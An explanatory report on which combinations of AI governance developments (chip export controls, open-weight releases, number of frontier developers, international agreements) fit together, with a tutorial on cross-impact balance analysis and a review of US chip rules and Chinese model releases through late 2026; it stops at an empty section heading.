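# Which Combinations of AI Governance Developments Are Mutually Consistent

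## The four developments and what it means for them to fit together

AI governance is the body of laws, policies, company practices and agreements between states that shapes how people build and use artificial intelligence. For the most capable systems, much of the debate concerns four developments: the limits that governments set on advanced AI chips, whether developers publish their models for anyone to download, how many developers work at or near the frontier of capability, and what states agree among themselves. These developments influence one another. For example, a chip ban changes who can compete, and a treaty is easier to negotiate between two parties than among ten. Some combinations of outcomes may therefore last, while others change soon after they arise. Cross-impact balance analysis, a method from scenario research, is one way to distinguish them.

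Whether two developments fit together can be hard to judge. One example is a binding international limit on AI training alongside the free release of models close to the best in the world. Training is the computation, spread over thousands of chips, that sets a model's parameters, or weights. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a limit of this kind. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in an inspected facility. People could keep using the models they already have. On that reading, the two developments are compatible, because the treaty governs training and a published model has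 already been trained.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the reason for doubt. (Barnett also worked on the draft treaty, and both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) Barnett argues that a training limit can leave existing models in use because they are not yet "catastrophically dangerous", a category that includes models able to cause mass harm and models that could substantially help someone build such a system. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If someone published the weights of a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, and Barnett considers such a release almost impossible to reverse.

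So the answer depends on what the published models can do and when the limit takes effect. The draft treaty puts the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and that of gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. The treaty would forbid anyone to train at that scale again, but it would not recall the copies already in circulation.

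### The descriptors and their states

Cross-impact analysts call each variable a descriptor and each value it can take a state. A combination is one state chosen for every descriptor.

| Descriptor | State | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compute controls (government limits on who may buy or use advanced AI chips, and for what) | Loose | Buyers in rival countries can get advanced chips with little hindrance |
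| | Unilateral | One country or bloc denies chips to its rivals |
| | Verified | States jointly accept limits on chips or their use, and can check one another |
| Near-frontier weights | Released | At least one developer publishes the weights of a model within months of the best |
| | Withheld | Developers near the frontier keep their weights to themselves |
| Leading developers | Few | No more than about five have a model within three months of the best |
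| | Many | More than that |
| Agreement between states | None | The main AI powers have no joint undertaking on advanced AI |
| | Voluntary | They have made joint undertakings without legal force |
| | Binding | They, including the United States and China, have accepted legal limits on developing or releasing advanced AI |

Two of the four descriptors have three possible states and the other two have two, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. Deciding which combination describes the world in December 2026 takes more judgment than it might appear from the table.

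Compute controls in December 2026 seem better described as "unilateral" than "loose". On 16 November the United States issued a rule restricting China's access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, and companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for licences, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). The United States did loosen its controls in January, when its export-control agency stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and began to review applications case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But sellers still need a licence.

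Near-frontier weights in December 2026 are released, meaning anyone can download models that trail the best closed ones by some months. This coding depends on whether models are compared with the current frontier or with a fixed threshold. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, counted "powerful open-weight models" as present only if someone had published a model that took more than 10^27 operations to train. gpt-oss-120B falls short of that threshold by a factor of 200, regardless of how close it was to its competitors. A fixed threshold suits questions about danger. The table uses a relative one, which suits questions about competition, because the other three descriptors concern the positions of states and companies relative to one another.

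Agreement between states in December 2026 counts as voluntary, but only barely. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported from the Chinese side. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun. An agreement to talk restrains neither country, so a stricter coder could reasonably enter "none".

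### How many developers are leading

The largest dispute is over how to count leading developers, because "leading" needs a cut-off. In December 2026, few developers count as leading if they must be within about three months of the best model, but many do if a year is close enough.

The choice of cut-off affects which countries count as being at the frontier. Scher and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind the United States and that the next actor after China is probably a couple of years behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models. Under either estimate, a three-month cut-off would include only American developers. A one-year cut-off would also include China, and a three-year cut-off would add other countries. A single release can change the gap,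 so a developer near the cut-off may cross it without any change in the underlying competition.

No cut-off is right for every purpose, and the choice should probably depend on how long the leaders would have to hold back. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did. A company deciding whether to delay a product by a few weeks can ignore a rival seven months behind, but the parties to the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind would have to consider almost everyone with the means to build data centres. Finke makes the related point that signatories' incentives at the time of signing may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next.

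The three-month rule in the table therefore identifies who sets the pace, but it probably understates how many parties an agreement would have to satisfy. It also doesn't distinguish companies from countries, which matters because two leading developers in different countries may need a treaty, even though five in the same country would answer to one government.

### Why separate forecasts do not settle it

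A natural approach would be to forecast each development and put the results together. Suppose that forecasters give a binding agreement by some date a 50 percent chance, and the release of near-frontier weights by the same date also 50 percent. Suppose further that both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. They are still compatible with very different futures:

| How the two are related | Binding, released | Binding, withheld | Not binding, released | Not binding, withheld |
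|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Each excludes the other | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Each comes only with the other | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The agreement and release each have a 50 percent chance in every row, but the chance of both ranges from 0 to 50 percent. In general, if two events have probabilities a and b, the chance of both is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. For example, if the two forecasts are 70 and 60 percent, the chance of both is between 30 and 60 percent.

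The problem gets worse with more variables. Three developments that are each 60 percent likely may never all occur together, because their 40 percent chances of failure add up to 120 percent and can cover every case. An analyst who combined the likelier outcome for each into a main scenario could be describing a future with zero probability. A full account of the four descriptors needs a probability for each of their 36 combinations. Since these must sum to one, 35 of them are free, whereas separate forecasts of the four descriptors supply only six numbers.

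Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield whose variables allowed 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each variable separately, with one exception, and so missed what Convergence Analysis calls combination effects. These effects can change which outcomes seem desirable as well as which seem likely. For example, someone might prefer that human-level AI arrive in twenty years rather than five, but prefer five if making such systems safe turned out to be easy.

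### Possible, self-reinforcing and probable

Saying that certain developments "fit together" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

In the weakest sense, a combination fits together if it is logically possible, meaning that the definitions of its states do not contradict one another. Verified controls are defined as limits that states accept jointly, so they cannot be combined with an agreement state of "none", which rules out four of the 36 combinations. The other 32 remain, including every one that pairs a binding agreement with released weights. Verified controls and a binding agreement are closely related, but either can exist without the other. States could sign a legally binding limit with no means of checking it, or let inspectors count chips under an informal understanding.

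A combination is self-reinforcing if each part helps keep the others in place. Barnett gives an example in a table of 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Chips that nobody can track make governments less willing to accept international inspection, and refusing inspection makes untracked chips a worse problem, so each condition makes the other harder to change. Cross-impact balance analysis tests for this property across all descriptors at once, using scores for how strongly each descriptor's state promotes or hinders the states of the others.

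How likely a combination is to arise is a separate question from whether it would last, and depends on where the world starts, what shocks occur and what particular leaders decide. A binding limit with verified controls might sustain itself once in force, because inspection would give each side grounds for trusting that the other was complying, but Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The combination of December 2026 already exists but may not last. Within a week of Bessent announcing the dialogue, Washington tightened its chip rules against the other party to it.

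CFG's scenario project shows how easily the three are confused. Its researchers defined nine yes-or-no parameters, which give 512 combinations, discarded those they found "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant", and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. One discarded group combined a developer at least a year ahead of all competitors, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no multilateral agreement. CFG treats these as incompatible, and they are if the leading developer is American. But a Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone would satisfy all three definitions, so the exclusion rests on an assumption about who leads, not on logic. CFG also dropped an arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic, which is a judgment of probability. It left out futures in which strong open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse because its researchers judged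 that policymakers had more to learn from the cases with misuse, not because they thought such futures improbable. If CFG had not published its reasons, a reader could not have told from the final list whether a missing future was contradictory, improbable or merely of less interest.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a cross-impact balance of these four developments. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) applies the method to energy. Barnett's table is similar and covers the right subject, but it records only where one loss of control causes or aggravates another. It has no entries for developments that hold each other back, so it cannot show where opposing pressures balance. CFG covers open weights, front-runners and treaties, but its nine parameters do not include compute controls, and its researchers eliminated combinations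 by discussion without scoring how the parameters influence one another.

An answer has to draw on several kinds of evidence: what happened after governments changed chip rules or companies published model weights, game-theoretic models, exercises in which people play governments and companies, and systematically collected expert judgments. The historical record is short, and several of the four developments usually changed at the same time. Models and exercises can hold some of them fixed, but the results then depend on assumptions their designers chose.

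## How a cross-impact balance is calculated

Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward published the first cross-impact method in 1968. They collected expert judgments about how events influence one another in a matrix, then used probabilities to calculate which futures were likely. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) recounts that forecasters widely adopted the method, but critics thought it based too much calculation on expert guesses.

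Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a scenario researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balance analysis in 2001 for a study of European electricity markets and published it in 2006. The analyst only adds up the experts' scores and compares them, without using probabilities. The method therefore does not show how likely any combination is, which *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) considers a problem when the purpose is to estimate risk.

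*Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) gives two reasons to calculate which combinations fit together instead of relying on thought and discussion alone, as CFG did. The first is that ten factors can influence one another in 90 ways, of which about half usually matter, while psychological research suggests that people can reliably handle only about seven interacting elements at once. The second is that ten factors with three possible states each form about 59,000 combinations, far more than a workshop can discuss. The four descriptors of AI governance can influence one another in only 12 ways, but that is still more than most people can keep in mind.

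Weimer-Jehle also cites the researcher Vanessa Schweizer, who compares the method with clinical psychology, where formal rules have tended to predict the course of individual cases better than experts discussing them together. The comparison supports applying judgments systematically, but it doesn't show that the judgments are right. Psychologists could check their formulas against what happened to patients, whereas nobody has a series of past AI treaties against which to check a matrix.

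### From judgments to a test

The analyst first chooses the descriptors and their states. Each descriptor's states must be mutually exclusive and cover every case, so that each combination contains exactly one state per descriptor.

Experts then make the cross-impact judgments. For each state of one descriptor and each state of another, they score how strongly the first directly promotes or hinders the second, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Each direction gets its own scores, so the effect of chip controls on the number of leading developers is scored separately from the effect of that number on chip controls. The experts should leave out indirect effects, because the calculation already accounts for them and scoring them would count them twice.

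The four descriptors of AI governance require 74 scores, more than the 35 probabilities needed for a full account of their combinations. The scores are easier to judge, however, because each concerns two states rather than a whole future. For larger problems, the method also requires fewer numbers. Ten descriptors with three states each require 810 scores, while a full account needs 59,048 probabilities.

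The scores can come from workshops, interviews, questionnaires, published research or the analyst alone. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* uses an AI model to simulate the experts. A score of zero can be ambiguous, whatever its source. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025), which applies the method to interacting global crises with 11 descriptors and 45 states, lists three possible meanings: the team saw little or no influence, saw influences in both directions that roughly cancel, or was too uncertain to judge. All three have the same effect on the calculation, so an analyst who wants to test the uncertain judgments later has to record which zeros reflect uncertainty.

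The analyst then tests each combination. For every descriptor, the impact score of a state is the sum of the judgments that the states of the other descriptors contribute to it. The combination is consistent if no descriptor has another state with a higher impact score than the one it is in. In symbols, let zᵢ be the state of descriptor i in the combination, and let Cᵢⱼ(k, l) be the judgment of how state k of descriptor i affects state l of descriptor j. The combination is consistent if, for every descriptor j and every rival state l,

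**Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)**

where each sum runs over all descriptors i other than j. The left side is the impact score of the state that descriptor j is in, and the right side is the score of the rival. With 36 combinations, an analyst could do all of this on paper. Most published studies use ScenarioWizard, a free program.

### Five people and one opinion

Weimer-Jehle illustrates the test with five people who influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, be indifferent or disagree, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Nine of the 20 possible influences between them are nonzero. Each cell below lists, in order, the scores for the second person agreeing, being indifferent and disagreeing.

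| Influence | First person agrees | First person is indifferent | First person disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom on Max | +1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Nancy on Max | +2, 0, −2 | 0, 0, 0 | −2, 0, +2 |
| Ray on Helen | +2, 0, −2 | 0, 0, 0 | −2, 0, +2 |
| Helen on Tom | +3, 0, −3 | 0, 0, 0 | −3, 0, +3 |
| Helen on Nancy | +2, 0, −2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Helen on Ray | +2, 0, −2 | 0, 0, 0 | −2, 0, +2 |
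| Max on Tom | +2, 0, −2 | 0, 0, 0 | −2, 0, +2 |
| Max on Nancy | +1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Max on Ray | −3, 0, +3 | −1, +2, −1 | +3, 0, −3 |

Most of these people lean towards the opinions of those they listen to. Ray is the exception, because he wants to disagree with Max. Nancy listens to Helen only when Helen agrees with the statement.

Suppose that Tom is indifferent, Nancy and Max disagree, and Ray and Helen agree. Helen's agreement contributes +3 to Tom agreeing, and Max's disagreement contributes −2, so agreement scores 1 for Tom. The other scores follow in the same way:

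| Person | Opinion in the combination | Score for agreeing | Score for indifference | Score for disagreeing | Lead over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Indifferent | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Nancy | Disagrees | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Ray | Agrees | 5 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Helen | Agrees | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Max | Disagrees | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ray, Helen and Max each hold the opinion that scores highest for them. Tom and Nancy do not, so the combination is inconsistent. Both should agree with the statement, because Helen influences them more strongly than Max does.

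An obvious repair is to move Tom and Nancy to agreement, but this changes the scores of the people they influence. Repeating the repair until nothing changes is called succession. Here it takes five steps (+ means agrees, 0 indifferent, − disagrees):

| Step | Tom | Nancy | Ray | Helen | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | − | + | + | − |
| 1 | + | + | + | + | − |
| 2 | + | + | + | + | + |
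| 3 | + | + | − | + | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + |
| 5 | − | + | − | − | + |

Once Tom and Nancy agree, they win over Max. Ray then switches to opposing Max, Helen follows Ray, and Tom follows Helen. Tom ends up disagreeing, even though the first correction moved him to agreement. The current inconsistencies in a combination can therefore be a poor predictor of where it will settle.

The final combination is one of only two among the 243 that are consistent. In the other, all five people are indifferent. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both combinations, although neither influences the other directly. They are linked through other people, such as Helen, who influences both. The method therefore captures indirect effects that no expert scored.

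Small asymmetries in the scores can also rule out combinations. The opposite of the final combination, with Nancy and Max disagreeing and everyone else agreeing, is inconsistent. Nancy would get +2 for agreement from Helen and only −1 from Max, so she would change her mind. Weimer-Jehle proves that the opposite of a consistent combination is always consistent too if every influence works the same way in reverse, but Nancy's selective attention to Helen breaks this condition.

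### Margins, basins and cycles

The consistency value is the smallest lead in a combination, and it measures how narrowly the combination passes or fails the test. One weakly supported descriptor is enough to make it low. The starting combination has a value of −2 because Nancy's lead is −2. In the split that succession reaches, the leads of Tom, Nancy, Ray, Helen and Max are 1, 1, 5, 2 and 1, so the value is 1. General indifference has a value of zero because everyone except Ray has a tie among all three opinions. Only Ray has a positive reason to be indifferent.

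The total impact score is the sum of the scores of all the chosen states. It is 10 for the split, 2 for general indifference and 8 for the inconsistent starting combination. A combination with a high total can therefore still be inconsistent, because strong support for Ray's opinion can hide the pressure on Nancy's.

A basin contains all the starting combinations from which succession leads to the same end point. If tied descriptors keep their current states, 242 of the 243 combinations in the example lead to the split, and the remaining one, general indifference, leads to itself. The share of combinations that lead to the split is not its probability, because neither real groups nor AI governance starts from a combination drawn at random.

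These basins also depend on the rule for moving descriptors. Weimer-Jehle describes four:

- **Global:** move every out-of-balance descriptor to its highest-scoring state at the same time. This is the usual rule, and the one in the table of steps.
- **Incremental:** move every out-of-balance descriptor, but only to a neighbouring state, such as from disagreement to indifference.
- **Local:** move only the descriptor that is furthest out of balance.
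- **Adiabatic:** order the descriptors from fastest to slowest, and move only the first that is out of balance.

All four rules stop at the same consistent combinations, since none of them moves a descriptor that is already in balance. But from the same starting point, they can reach different ones. Suppose everyone is indifferent except Ray, who agrees. Under the global rule, Ray returns to indifference and Helen adopts his old opinion at the same time. Helen then persuades Tom and Nancy, they persuade Max, and the group ends in the split. Under the local rule, Ray moves first because he is out of balance by 3 and Helen by only 2. Helen then has no reason to move, so the group returns to general indifference. The basin of general indifference contains three combinations under the local rule and one under the global rule.

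The rule can affect whether succession ends. For example, suppose two colleagues each want to be in the office only when the other is. The consistent states are both in the office and both at home. If one is in the office and the other is at home, the global rule makes both switch, so they swap places forever, which is called a cycle. If only one of them moves at a time, they are together after one step.

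Other cycles occur whichever succession rule is used. For example, suppose an imitator copies whatever a trendsetter wears, and the trendsetter changes outfits whenever the two match. No pair of outfits satisfies both, so the matrix has no consistent combination and succession can only cycle. Because the number of combinations is finite, succession always ends in either a consistent combination or a cycle.

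The adiabatic rule has some appeal for AI governance because a government can rewrite an export rule in weeks, while a treaty may take years, so it would be odd to let both change at every step. The choice of succession rule does not affect which combinations are consistent, but it does affect any claim about which of them the world is heading for.

### Differences between experts that cancel out

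Some differences in how experts use the rating scale don't affect which combinations are consistent. Suppose one expert writes +3, 0 and −3 for the effect of Helen's agreement on Tom's three possible opinions, while another writes 6, 3 and 0. The second expert's numbers are all 3 higher, so when Helen agrees, the scores of Tom's opinions all rise by the same extra amount and their order stays the same. Weimer-Jehle calls these three numbers a judgment group, meaning the scores for one state's effect on each state of another descriptor. Adding any constant to every number in a judgment group leaves the consistent combinations unchanged. Weimer-Jehle recommends choosing the constant so that each group sums to zero, which makes support for one state appear as opposition to its rivals.

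An expert can also be more emphatic than others throughout a column, which contains all the scores for influences on one descriptor. If an expert doubles every score in Max's column, Max's impact scores all double, so the highest stays the highest. The same is true of any positive multiplier, and the multiplier can differ from column to column.

This does not hold for rows. If someone scores Max's influence on everyone else with numbers twice as large, Max now influences Tom more than Helen does. The example then has four consistent combinations instead of two, and the original split is not among them. So it is safer to give each expert a whole column than a whole row. That may be inconvenient, because a specialist in chip controls may know more about what controls do than about what makes governments adopt them.

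Experts may use 1, 2 and 3 to mean only "weak", "moderate" and "strong", but the calculation treats two moderate influences as outweighing one strong influence in the other direction. They would not outweigh it if "strong" were worth 5. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) warns that stretching the scale unevenly can change which combinations are consistent, even if the labels stay in the same order. It therefore describes consistent combinations as properties of a particular panel's judgment, not as equilibria measured in the world.

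Weimer-Jehle proves another invariance for constant pressures. If something pushes towards a state regardless of what the other descriptors do, the analyst can attribute the push to any of them, or split it between several, without changing any impact score. The analyst can therefore include in the matrix a background influence that has no descriptor of its own, such as public opinion, as long as it doesn't vary.

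Unequal multipliers for different columns do change the leads, and with them the consistency value and the total impact score. They can also change the basins under the local rule, which compares how far different descriptors are out of balance. In the case where only Ray agrees, doubling the scores for Helen's opinions puts her out of balance by 4, so she moves before Ray, and the group no longer returns to indifference. If the experts who scored different columns used the scale differently, a ranking by consistency value may partly reflect those differences.

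### The same inequality in game theory

Game theorists have studied the consistency condition under another name. *Social Network Games* (2012) defines a polymatrix game as one in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each of the other players. Ann's payoff from Bob depends on what the two of them do, not on what Carol does.

A cross-impact matrix becomes such a game if each descriptor is a player, each state is a possible move, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) is the payoff that player j receives from player i. The left side of the consistency condition is then player j's total payoff, and the right side is what j would receive by switching to l while everyone else stayed put. The condition holds when no player could do better by switching alone, which is the definition of a pure Nash equilibrium ("pure" means that players don't randomise their moves). The consistent combinations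 are therefore exactly the pure equilibria of the game. Practitioners know of this connection. *Cross-Impact Bilanzanalyse (CIB)*, a method sheet from the German energy research project ENavi, describes the algorithm as optimisation in the sense of a Nash equilibrium.

Results about polymatrix games also apply to cross-impact balances. A polymatrix game may have no pure equilibrium, just as the trendsetter and the imitator have no consistent combination. Every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but it's hard to see what randomising between a binding treaty and none would mean for a descriptor. *Social Network Games* also proves that deciding whether a polymatrix game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. Checking a proposed equilibrium is quick, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every large game. With only 36 combinations, though, it is easy to check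 them all.

*Constrained Pure Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2016) studies whether a game has a pure equilibrium that includes given choices for some of the players. Policymakers might ask a similar question. In cross-impact terms, an analyst could fix a binding agreement and released weights and ask whether any states of the other two descriptors would complete a consistent combination.

At least one consistent combination exists whenever each pair of states promotes or hinders each other to the same degree. Weimer-Jehle proves this by tracking the total impact score. Suppose a descriptor moves to a state whose score is higher by 2. Because influence is equal in both directions, the support it gives to the others also rises by 2, and the total rises by 4. If descriptors move one at a time, the total rises at every step, so succession can never return to an earlier combination and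 must stop at a consistent one. The two colleagues meet this condition, which is why they cycle only when both move at once. Political influences are seldom equal in both directions. For example, a chip ban may greatly affect a foreign developer that can do little about the ban.

Unlike the players in a game, descriptors have no aims. A score of +2 from released weights to "many" leading developers would mean only that releases help more developers stay near the frontier. So the total impact score does not measure welfare, and a consistent combination with a high total may be one that everybody dislikes.

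Real agents also look ahead. A government may keep a costly chip control because it expects to trade it for concessions later, whereas succession moves a descriptor as soon as the current scores favour another state. The matrix reflects these expectations only if the experts allowed for them when scoring.

Descriptors also do not correspond one-to-one with decision-makers. The United States government affects both chip controls and international agreements, and it could offer to relax the controls in return for an agreement. The consistency test considers only one change at a time, so a combination can pass because neither change would last alone, even though making both together would lead to another consistent combination. Negotiation can therefore still change a consistent combination, which matters when one of the descriptors is itself an agreement.

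### Effects that need two causes at once

Adding pairwise scores seems to leave out joint effects. Suppose states accept verified chip controls only if they have both a reason to want them and a reliable way to inspect. Neither condition has much effect alone, so adding their separate effects looks like the wrong model.

For this kind of case, addition is enough. Weimer-Jehle gives scores that reproduce a logical "and". Each missing condition contributes +2 to "no" and −2 to "yes", while each condition that is present contributes −1 to "no" and +1 to "yes". The sums are:

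| Conditions present | Score for "no" | Score for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | −4 |
| One | 1 | −1 |
| Both | −2 | 2 |

"Yes" wins only when both conditions are present, because the absence of one counts for more than the presence of the other.

Pairwise scores cannot represent some joint effects. For example, a staircase light with a switch at each end may be on only when exactly one switch is up. In a matrix, the lead of "on" over "off" would be the sum of two amounts, one for each switch's position. The leads for the two cases with exactly one switch up must have the same total as the leads for the two cases with both switches up or both down, because each total contains the same four amounts. But the first total has to be positive and the second negative, so no scores will work.

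An auxiliary descriptor solves the problem. Its two states show whether both switches are up, and the "and" scores determine which state it is in. Suppose each switch that is up adds 2 to the lead of "on", a constant pressure subtracts 1, and the auxiliary descriptor subtracts 4 when both switches are up. The lead is then −1 with no switch up, +1 with one, and −1 with both, so "on" leads only when exactly one switch is up, as required.

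Weimer-Jehle's universality theorem generalises this. A matrix can express "and" and "not", which are enough to build any rule that maps a finite set of states to other states. So for any finite system, some matrix has the right consistent combinations. Weimer-Jehle presents this as a proof that the method is equivalent to a universal computer, though any single matrix has only a finite number of combinations.

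In principle, the theorem resolves the objection that pairwise addition is too simple. However, the matrix may need more descriptors and states than the original problem, and each auxiliary descriptor with two states doubles the number of combinations. A computer can easily handle this when starting from 36 combinations. The greater difficulty is recognising the joint effect. The theorem shows that a correct matrix exists, but a panel scoring one pair at a time may not produce it.

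Weimer-Jehle's 2023 book also covers a more direct approach, in which the analyst fills in a separate matrix for each state of the descriptor that changes the others' effects. For example, if released weights weakened chip controls only without a binding agreement, the analyst could use one matrix for combinations with an agreement and another for those without. The experts would have to give two scores for each influence that the agreement alters.

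## How compute controls, open-weight releases and the number of leading developers affect one another

Compute controls, open releases of near-frontier weights and the number of leading developers can each affect the other two, which makes six possible effects. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, when the United States changed its chip rules several times and Chinese companies released many of the strongest open-weight models.

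### US chip rules since 2022

The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, but it has tightened the restrictions at some times and loosened them at others. The table below draws on ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and a client note from another law firm, Greenberg Traurig. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency.

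| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need licences to send certain advanced chips to China |
| November 2023 | They also need licences to supply companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever those companies operate |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out worldwide chip licensing and adds controls on some model weights |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
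| December 2025 | President Trump says that Nvidia may sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers and pay the United States 25 percent of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that the 2023 requirement still applies |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access through overseas data centres, adds five countries to the licence requirement and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule |

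The January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, partly opened chip exports to China. A seller's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume it ships to American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent large numbers of restricted chips from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for chips in any data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Morrison Foerster put the threshold for a "significant volume" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision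 of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is nearly 50 times the threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which would require inspection above 16 H100s. Data centres that already exceed the US threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

Many chips reached China despite the rules. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. The three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, and much of their evidence is private. The public evidence is trade statistics. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports that Taiwan records to China, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan counts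 them by where it ships them. Taiwanese servers that pass through a third country therefore appear only in the Chinese figures. Some are ordinary servers, which China may legally buy, but those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which Nanos and colleagues consider too high unless many contain AI chips.

"Unilateral" controls have therefore meant different things at different times, so it is hard to say how much restriction any Chinese developer actually faced.

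### From chip controls to open release

A company that sells access to a model needs chips to run it for every customer. If it publishes the weights, customers and cloud providers can run the model on their own chips. Compute controls may therefore make publication more attractive to a Chinese developer that wants foreign users but lacks the hardware to serve them. The November rule could strengthen this incentive. It covers computing power supplied to or for Chinese companies, but it apparently would not cover an overseas cloud provider that downloads a Chinese model and runs it for its own customers.

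The pattern of releases fits this explanation loosely. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), gives a timeline of important open-weight models. Chinese companies released two of the eight models from 2023 and 2024, and nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss. But the controls began more than two years before Chinese companies dominated the list. The delay may only show how long it took them to build models worth publishing. Meta, which faced no chip restrictions, released four of the eight models from 2023 and 2024.

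The developers' own explanations give the theory little support. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's main problem. But he said DeepSeek published its models because a closed model gives only a temporary advantage and openness helps attract talented people. The same month, Mark Zuckerberg gave more commercial reasons for Meta's releases, saying that the company doesn't rely on selling access to models for revenue and didn't want to depend on a competitor's platform. Such statements are weak evidence, because a founder has little to gain from telling customers that a release makes up for missing hardware.

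*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) offers an explanation of open-weight releases that does not depend on chip controls. Under what Foster calls "strategic market openness", companies competing for technological leadership give away a model so that other businesses will build on it and turn it into products, which may give the developer influence over those businesses. This would lead challengers in any country to publish weights, and American ones do. Amazon, for example, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026.

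Two Chinese companies subject to the same export rules made opposite decisions about publishing model weights in November 2026. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and kept its weights closed. Alibaba had published the weights of a "Max" model only once before, with Qwen3.8-Max in August, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). The break with past practice was therefore smaller than Stan's contrast with earlier Qwen flagships suggests. Alibaba still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

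Alibaba's decision cannot have been a response to the new chip rule, which BIS filed on the day of the launch. The decision fits the hardware explanation, since Alibaba runs a large cloud business and can probably serve customers itself more easily than Moonshot can. But a cloud business also gives Alibaba a commercial reason to make customers come to it, with or without chip controls. The effect of controls on releases is therefore contested. Controls probably make Chinese developers with few chips of their own somewhat more likely to release weights, and one such developer is enough to put near-frontier weights in the "released" state.

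### From open release to chip controls

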